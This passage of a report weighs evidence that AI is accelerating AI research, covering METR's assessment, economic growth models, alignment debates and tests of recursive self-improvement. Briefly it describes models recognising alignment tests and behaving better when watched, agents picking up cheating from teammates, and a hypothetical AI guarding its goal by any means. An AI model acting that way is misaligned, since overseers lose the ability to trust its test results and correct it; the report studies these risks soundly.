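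| October 2026 | Anthropic staff voting with emoji on Slack, about the best internal model | about 12 times (average) |

The rise could be informative even if every figure is discounted, but the polls used different methods, and METR treated the last one as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised another survey of Anthropic staff, which the company used to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a "no".

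Outsiders may also misunderstand what staff mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a strict reading of the fourfold figure, in which AI would be as valuable to Anthropic as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at only about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

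Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That was too little to explain the jump in scores that came with Mythos Preview, so in spring 2026 Todd favoured other causes. If the estimate is right, it also fits METR's view that causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began.

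### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

AI also writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but in October 2026 the laboratory said that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

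If both companies' measurements are right, a laboratory can have AI write most of its code without its models improving much faster. The share of code that AI writes is therefore weak evidence of acceleration at Anthropic or anywhere else. DeepMind might also use AI less effectively in research, or its index might omit some of the gains.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to give a different account. The News International reported on an interview, published on 29 November, in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. The two statements could both be true if the contribution grew during the autumn, or if he was using the phrase loosely, to mean any help that AI gives to AI development. His remark included no numbers, so it is weaker evidence than a measured index and does not overturn the October result.

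OpenAI has reported mainly on what its agents can do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November it published the task success rates given in the last section and reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A company would be unlikely to allow that much use if the agents were no help. But neither spending nor success on delegated tasks shows how much sooner OpenAI's next model will arrive.

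### What the public trends show

The best score on Epoch AI's public index of AI progress had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend. Todd had written in the spring that the next one or two big releases would be a crucial sign, so this result counts in favour of acceleration, although a single record is only a small departure from the trend.

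Early estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd guesses that the results differ because Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, which matter more for AI research. However, a reader pointed out that the Epoch estimate was converted from Anthropic's data, so the two results are not independent.

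The pace had also risen once before. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizons of models released since 2024 have doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The old rate was one doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. Epoch's index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that took people about four minutes, so AI can hardly have done much of the research behind that change.

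New training methods are a more likely cause. Developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its computing budget for this can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips, but once it uses half, it can at most double the amount unless the whole budget grows. *METR Time Horizons* therefore includes a forecast in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

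The benchmark can no longer test that forecast well. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's existing tasks can measure. The tasks also come from software, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the graph for often implying that AI will soon replace a large share of all knowledge workers.

### Two readings of the same curves

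People disagreed about the meaning of these trends before METR's assessment. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held in July 2025 by a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who saw AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation, and others who saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR's results have made the second view harder to hold about Anthropic, but other causes could still explain part of the change:

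| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a much larger model | METR ruled out faster growth in training compute |
| Chance, or Anthropic catching up | Anthropic had been behind on the index; the estimate for all developers is only 1.4 | Later internal models stayed on the faster trend |
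| Hiring | One researcher called it probably the biggest factor | METR judged AI the main cause by October 2026, for reasons that Anthropic redacted |
| New training methods | The pace rose in 2024 without much help from AI | METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the latest rise comes on top of that one |
| AI helping researchers | METR's judgement; staff reports of trying far more ideas | DeepMind found no speed-up despite heavy use of AI |

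Some of these causes overlap. If AI helped a researcher find a better training method, the improvement belongs in both of the last two rows.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the public version of the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, and that AI must be speeding up the company's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

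Cotra works backwards through the same steps that shrink the code figure. Models improve through both software and training compute. If only software has sped up, it must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for the uncertainty about AI's role. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments has grown no faster than before, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour gain by October would have to be higher. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, and notes that this is close to the staff's figure of 12.

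The calculation depends heavily on its inputs. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the required gain would be about 3 to 5 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The Slack polls are also too imprecise to provide much confirmation. But Cotra's basic point is sound, because the finished model also depends on chips and training time, so it improves by less than researchers' productivity does.

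Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A sceptic can use the same model to argue that AI's help must keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI stopped getting better at research, progress would drift back towards the old trend. METR's doubling is consistent with both continued acceleration and a return to the earlier pace.

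The result is stronger evidence because careful observers had not expected it. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Expert opinion alone is a less reliable guide. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later described them as "alien tools" that were shaking up the profession.

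## Would the gains reach the world, and would they be good?

Faster progress inside AI companies benefits everyone else only if it leads to better medicines, goods and services, and if the AI systems that do the work have aims people find acceptable. Researchers can use history and some early data to study how the benefits spread. The evidence about aims consists of arguments about AI systems that don't exist yet and experiments on much weaker models.

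### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. He had in mind an AI that could do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and telling people or robots how to run them.

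Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make them ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck, and some could have been made much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. However, this example was chosen with hindsight, and it leaves out discoveries about bacteria that never produced a useful tool.

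How much faster biology as a whole would move depends on how these discoveries combine with the other sources of progress. Suppose they account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half doesn't speed up. If the two halves simply add up, progress is 5.5 times as fast, and a decade brings 55 years' worth. But if every new treatment needs a discovery stage and then an equally long stage that AI cannot shorten, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times, or 18 years' worth in a decade.

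Amodei thinks the later stages can be shortened too. In his view, clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he expects delays of about a year for drugs that work very well. That is plausible for a treatment whose benefits appear quickly, but harder to achieve for a drug against ageing, which happens over decades. For such drugs, he hopes better animal and cell experiments will reduce the need for human trials.

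This forecast is cautious compared with predictions of an intelligence explosion. Amodei doubted that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. He also expected AI's help in building better AI to matter less than people imagine. A critic quoted in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years, without explaining why it would stop there.

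### Are discoveries coming faster?

If AI can speed up science, the rate of discovery should already be rising in some fields. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looked for a change in that rate in public records up to August 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest acceleration was in finding security flaws. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, of which AI found at least 18. The count for Firefox rose from 210 in 2025 to 342 by early August 2026. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose much less. The security firm VulnCheck counted 10% more of these in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the total number of recorded flaws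 rose by 45%. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the gap may narrow.

Mathematics had probably accelerated as well, but this was harder to measure. The number of combinatorics papers posted to the preprint site arXiv roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers did not seem to contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. Output per author had risen since November 2022, but mostly because teams had grown.

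METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and that pace has not changed recently. This puzzled METR because AI developers had reported impressive results on similar problems. Companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, or people may have spent far more on AI for finding security flaws.

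Two of METR's series have since changed. METR's list of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had shown only one solution, from 2002–2003, until AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The other series was for the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows as the tables of numbers get larger. Six human improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known value by just 0.0024, to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the true value is 2.25.

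These are major discoveries but weak evidence for Amodei's forecast. A lower exponent does not necessarily speed up calculations at the sizes engineers use, and a computer can check a proof far faster than doctors can test a cure. METR's study has no series for biology, where scientists usually judge each other's work by argument rather than by a single number.

### The tasks that machines cannot do

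A burst of discoveries might still have little effect on the economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains this through "weak links", tasks that limit the whole when they go slowly or badly. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet Jones notes that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970 would have predicted such ordinary growth if they had known how cheap computing would become.

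Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) builds a growth model on this idea. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes the tasks strong complements. At that elasticity, AI that did half of the economy's work (measured by cost) for free could raise output at most 2.7-fold if all the freed workers and equipment moved to the other half, or by only 35% if none did. If AI took over 90% of the work, the limits would be about 27-fold and 2.7-fold.

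Gains can therefore be very large even with weak links, but their size depends on how many tasks machines can do and how easily people change jobs. In the model, growth becomes explosive only when machines take over the last human tasks in both research and production.

Jones and Tonetti model two scenarios. If AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite in the model, but not until around 2060.

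Jones and Tonetti's evidence for weak links includes the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and then fell to 3.0%, although computing power kept growing enormously. Their model predicts this when something becomes abundant but cannot replace scarcer inputs. Their estimates of past automation are less secure, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over each year. They call this method "heroic" and warn that their numbers may change.

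Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links account for much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists. The timing of automation matters too. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Past automation usually needed a new machine for each kind of task, whereas one general AI model could take over many tasks at once. If such models arrive, history will be a poor guide to how long the weak links last.

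### How long electricity and computers took

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, and their share reached about half only around 1920. The surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, some 40 years after the power station opened. At first, many factories replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

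Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in about 1995, 24 years after the first microprocessor went on sale, and slowed again about a decade later.

AI can spread faster because most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs. In *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Nolan (2026) reports that 56.1% of businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp were paying for AI in August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. But that share had risen by only 0.4 percentage points in a month. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's head of economics, believed that, apart from coding agents, AI companies had yet to build a product that made most office workers meaningfully more productive.

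Among the 1% of companies that spent most on AI, monthly spending per employee fell by 9.7%, but companies were using more AI output. Its price had fallen by 41% since March, and companies were choosing cheaper models. The more important problem for the optimistic scenario is that many businesses did not want the strongest models for ordinary work, so better models may do little for them until they reorganise their work, as the factories did. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption lags well behind ability, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's "neutral" rating for productivity growth in July 2026.

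Nolan also describes an essay in which the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. Becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year. Moll lists five conditions for an explosion:

- Automation spreads far faster than it ever has.
- People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
- There is enough demand for all the extra output.
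- No major cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI improves itself through automated research.

If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only 17%. They are not independent, since an AI that improved itself quickly might also be easier to adopt, but the list shows how much has to happen outside AI laboratories.

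### Who would receive the gains

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026) presents three scenarios for the United States in 2030. Jones helped to develop the model behind them. The last column multiplies each scenario's total output by the share that goes to workers:

| Scenario | What AI does | Output compared with no AI | Workers' share | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
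| Modest | About as much as the internet did | +1.6% | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion |
| Substantial | Can do half of all knowledge work, but companies use it for less | +8.3% | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion |
| Extreme | Does nearly all knowledge work by itself | +32.4% | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion |

Workers as a group would earn almost the same in all three scenarios. In the extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income would go to the owners of capital, while pay for knowledge workers would fall by more than 10% and unemployment would rise above typical recession levels. Anthropic says this scenario would probably require both recursively self-improving AI and fast adoption.

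The model leaves out new government policies, very capable robots and possible catastrophes. Some economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, but more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Its results are therefore not a forecast, but they show that rapid growth need not benefit most people within a few years.

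In May, Fortune (2026) reported a more hopeful view of work from Amodei. He argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. The weak links would then keep people employed. But this holds only if there is enough demand for ten times the output, and only until AI can do the last 10% too.

Jones adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while speeding up its dangers. Growing the economy requires improving nearly every link, whereas an attacker has to break only one. The rise in reported security flaws is a concrete reason for this worry, although VulnCheck's figures suggest that attacks had not yet risen to match.

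### Does intelligence bring better aims?

All these forecasts assume that AI does what people want. Amodei acknowledges this in a 2026 follow-up, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes the earlier essay as a dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. Some other optimists expect greater intelligence itself to make AI safer.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel debated this with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They discussed an imaginary AI that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought the goal was stupid and doubted that a highly intelligent system would keep it. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards. Both had defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals,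 and under that definition an AI could be brilliant at making images of Mickey Mouse.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel accepted that this might be true in principle but thought it had little bearing on the AI people would build. He proposed an "interdependency thesis" instead, which holds that intelligence and goals strongly influence each other in practice. He expected a mind that learned from the real world to drift away from foolish goals.

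Muehlhauser expected the opposite. An AI that changed its final goal would be less likely to achieve the original one, so a capable planner would protect the goal it had. He imagined a machine whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which it would pursue "by whatever means necessary". AI has since proved the hypothesis, but it did so because people asked it to, so the proof does not test his argument about a machine with that as its only final goal.

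The dispute depends on whether advanced AI will have fixed, explicit goals. Goertzel argued that pursuing explicit goals takes so much computation that real minds must also rely on other processes, which can change what they want. Today's language models seem closer to his picture than to Muehlhauser's, since they absorb many habits from human writing and have no single written goal. But good aims could change too. In a later essay, Goertzel suggested that in a struggle between powerful AI systems, those willing to build successors very different from themselves would tend to win. Such a struggle would favour powerful systems whether or not they were kind.

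Members of the Singularity Institute often argued that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel's best point in reply was that nobody builds AI by picking minds at random, because developers design it, teach it and use it among people. Muehlhauser conceded that his colleagues commonly believed AI built without a theory of how to make it friendly would almost surely destroy humanity, but had never published a clear, formal argument for this. Goertzel admitted that he could not fully justify his own belief that a well-raised AI would be benevolent. The fairest conclusion, from a reader's comment on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, is that neither side knew which goals go with very great power to achieve them, so an AI's power alone is no reason to expect its goals to be good or bad.

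In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel argues that intelligence and values are linked. He writes that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans care about a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do. But mammals evolved to care for their young, and an AI has no such history. He also cites language models as evidence, because developers can influence their behaviour through training. That supports his hope that people can teach AI good values, but it does not show that intelligence produces them, because training might also instil bad ones.

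### What training has changed in real models

Researchers can train current models on one kind of situation and test them in another. Kutasov and colleagues did this with older Claude models at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test made of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on stories of AI systems behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, also helped.

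Training on cases very similar to the test was less useful, because it improved scores on that test but not in separate audits. The study is good evidence that some kinds of training carry over to new situations. It also suggests that a model's behaviour depends on what people teach it as well as on how capable it is. This supports Goertzel's emphasis on upbringing more than his belief that intelligence works against foolish goals.

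Such successes are not the norm. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the company's models, so this is a frank assessment from a developer that has worked hard on the problem. Both accounts can be true, because one method can work well on several tests while most attempts fall short.

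The tests are also becoming less reliable. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported for METR on 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour might behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a near-zero score for misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model can recognise the test.

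None of these studies tests what the optimistic scenario assumes about much stronger AI. Kutasov and colleagues measured how models behaved in situations that people designed and could judge. In a takeoff, AI systems would do work that people could no longer easily check, and would train their own successors. They would also work in large groups, and agents in Vaid's study picked up cheating from teammates even though few cheated alone.

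Small risks of failure could add up over many generations of AI. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on good aims to the next, those aims would have about a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations. Developers could improve those odds by finding and correcting mistakes, but they would need tests that the models could not recognise as tests and enough time between generations to run them.

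## Tests that could separate the scenarios

Few existing studies can distinguish between the scenarios. Better tests are possible, but many require data or computing power that only AI companies have.

### Why the existing estimates are weak

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate about a software intelligence explosion needs experiments. They first tried to estimate the returns to research, r, from existing data, but the result depended on how they measured research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that their central estimates for three fields of AI ran from 1.2 to 1.9 when they counted published papers. When they used OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, their estimate of r was just below 1.

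The OpenAI calculation is short. The efficiency of AI software roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it took about two-thirds of the research budget. In natural logarithms:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

Both measures of effort are incomplete. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of language models that came from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and computers misses the work OpenAI uses from universities and rival companies. University research probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r. If total effort grew 2.5-fold a year instead of about 3.2-fold, r would be 1.2.

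The data on progress are also poor. For most fields of AI, researchers have only an average rate of improvement, with no year-by-year record, so they have to assume that the rate was constant. The equation behind r also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough researchers, the equation gives an enormous improvement within minutes, although their experiments would still take time to run.

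### Experiments on AI research

Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how much progress comes from better data. Researchers could train old and new model designs on old and new datasets, then compare how much computing power each combination needs to reach the same performance. If data explained most of the gains, an explosion would look less likely, because running more AI researchers does not automatically produce new data. That result would not be decisive, since AI systems might learn to produce and filter good data themselves. Patel and Han's comparison of older and newer designs was a small version of this experiment.

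A company could test for a computing bottleneck by giving research teams the randomised budgets described earlier and counting the useful improvements each team finds. If teams with small budgets did nearly as well as teams with large ones, that would favour an explosion on a fixed supply of chips. If results rose and fell with the budget, that would favour the sceptics.

The teams would have to differ greatly in the amount of labour they use. In the formula given earlier for combining labour and computing power, doubling labour alone raises research output by 33% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2. Ordinary variation between teams could easily hide that gap. With ten times the labour, output rises to 1.8 or 4.3 times its original level, respectively, and those results are much easier to tell apart. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of human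 researchers in such an experiment, which would make differences in labour of that size more affordable.

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether improvements found in small models still work in much larger ones. If most did, that would be evidence for an intelligence explosion without more chips. Gundlach and colleagues' work is evidence against one, but a proper test would cost as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run it.

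Existing records of where AI improvements came from could provide some evidence. If most came from the companies with the most chips, computing power is probably the main constraint. If they came from the same few people wherever those people worked, research skill matters more, and AI systems with that skill could speed up progress.

### Is an improved system a better improver?

A rising benchmark score does not show that an AI system has become better at improving AI systems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) give an example in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Suppose two systems both score zero, but any method of improvement would add 10 points to the first and 80 to the second. If an old method were used on the first system and a new method on the second, the new method would look eight times as effective, even though the two methods are equally good.

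A swap test compares an earlier and a later improver by having each work on a copy of the same system with the same budget. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test. Only 22% of the 90 studies repeated the whole process and checked the results, and the share was 14% in a sample that people had coded independently.

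The existing swap tests mildly support the optimistic scenario. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the updated improver added 7.2 points to a system, compared with 4.9 for the original. In an older study, an improver that had improved itself helped when it used GPT-4 but not when it used weaker models. But these are gains from one improver to another, and an explosion needs such gains to continue.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a more demanding comparison between an agent that rewrote its own code and one that engineers had developed over two years. The first agent spent eight days on the rewriting, while the language models it used stayed the same. It tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. Its score on hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the engineers' agent.

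The number of accepted rewrites is poor evidence by itself. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a system tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far, it will accept about four because of random scoring errors. In two further runs by Srikanth and colleagues, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The better evidence is that the final agent from the main run matched or beat the human-engineered one on four benchmarks that were not used to select it.

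Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether a self-improved agent could run the process better than the human-engineered agent that had produced it. They call this an ignition test. Each agent ran the process three times from the same starting point. After 50 steps, the average scores were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. They consider the result inconclusive and say that enough runs to settle the question would be too expensive.

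A test of sustained acceleration would need to compare improvers from several generations. Suppose five successive improvers each worked on a copy of the same system at equal cost. The loop would be getting stronger if they added 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15 points, but weakening if they added 5, 6, 6.5, 6.7 and 6.8. Tracking one system over time can't replace this test, because the gains also depend on how much room the system has left to improve on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues describe a system whose gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38 over three rounds. This pattern could count against the optimistic scenario, but a good improver would also produce it if the system were approaching the limit of what the benchmarks could measure.

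### What companies could publish

AI companies have already released useful data, but two METR researchers who worked on the model by Cunningham and colleagues say there is much more they could release. The paper's wish list includes:

- the computing power used to train models since 2024, and how fast training has become more efficient at different scales
- how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, with enough detail to follow each over time
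- total research spending, with an index of the prices companies pay for chips and staff
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how well agents do on real training problems

Spending on AI researchers is the largest gap in the published data. Anthropic has published the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, that share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The increase is striking, but it does not show how much the automated work contributed to better models.

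Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model helps researchers. A company could give Claude Opus 4.7 to half its researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 to the rest. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the trial could check whether it raises research productivity by the 15% that a self-sustaining loop would need. Everyone would still have AI, which would avoid the problem that ended METR's earlier trials.

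The trial would need about 1,250 people in each group to measure the gain with a standard error of two percentage points, if researchers' output typically varied by 50% around the average. Comparing models four points apart would require far fewer people, because the threshold would then be a gain of about 75%, compared with 41% if each point produced the 9% gain that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from past data. Even so, a trial lasting a few weeks would miss research whose value became clear only months later.

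Generation times, which Ord wants companies to report, would help show how fast a loop could run. In Burtsev's model, the time between AI generations eventually limits the speed of a strong loop, however much research is going on. If each generation multiplies an advantage by 1.2, the advantage doubles in 3.8 generations. That is almost two years with six-month generations and less than four months with one-month generations.

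A company would need to report how much each generation improved on the last, as well as how long it took. Otherwise it could appear to speed up by replacing one large release with six small ones. Evidence that cycles were getting shorter while the gains stayed as large would favour an explosion. If cycles stopped getting shorter, or the gains shrank as the cycles did, that would favour gradual change.

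### How past forecasts have fared

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that many papers describe AI progress as fast, but few report how fast it has been or whether anyone expected it. Dated forecasts are useful because they commit people to specific predictions.

Ray Kurzweil has made more predictions than most forecasters. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct, but volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 to be clearly wrong. Some of his errors concerned people's habits more than technical ability. He expected people to dictate most of their text to computers by 2009, but they kept typing. Such errors support scepticism about adoption. However, his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 now looks much less extreme than it did when he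 made it.

*AI 2027* provides a sharper test because it gave numbers for a fast takeoff. The forecasters reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that progress on their quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They added that, leaving aside any help from AI, slower growth in computing power and staff could delay it further.

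This error is only modest evidence for gradual change, because 65% of an extremely fast pace is still fast. The grading also came before METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, three of the *AI 2027* forecasters moved towards its more cautious view during 2025, and two of them moved back in early 2026. The forecasters are responding to evidence, but they have changed their minds often enough that their latest dates need wide margins of error.

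*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* left that prediction open because nobody had demonstrated an AI doing research from start to finish. It also found that, even by the most generous estimate, AI revenue was about $60 billion a year, well below the roughly $100 billion Aschenbrenner had sketched. The shortfall supports doubts about adoption more than doubts about capability.

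Expert forecasters, by contrast, have sometimes underestimated AI progress, as when they gave AI little chance of a gold-medal score in mathematics by 2025. In another METR study that year, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better software, would triple by 2029. The median forecaster with an excellent record gave 8%. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is nearer to a doubling and uses a different measure. It does not prove the forecasters wrong, but it makes the 8% look low.

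Forecasts of human-level AI from broader groups are harder to score. Burtsev cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, and a later panel of 205 experts whose median forecast was 2050. We won't be able to test these forecasts for years unless human-level AI arrives much earlier.

Even forecasts for the following year often fail. The State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. A hit rate alone does not favour either scenario, because it does not show whether the failed forecasts were too bold or too cautious. *AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality* describes a better format that lists the evidence for and against each prediction and what would change its status.

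Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A much larger rise would favour the optimists, while a rise near 1.4% would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

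### What would change researchers' minds

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

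They disagreed more about how hard it would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

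Company researchers see unreleased systems, which could make them better informed. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, and some interviewees thought the companies had reason to exaggerate. Academics described the opposite pressure. One said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the counts do not estimate opinion across the field.

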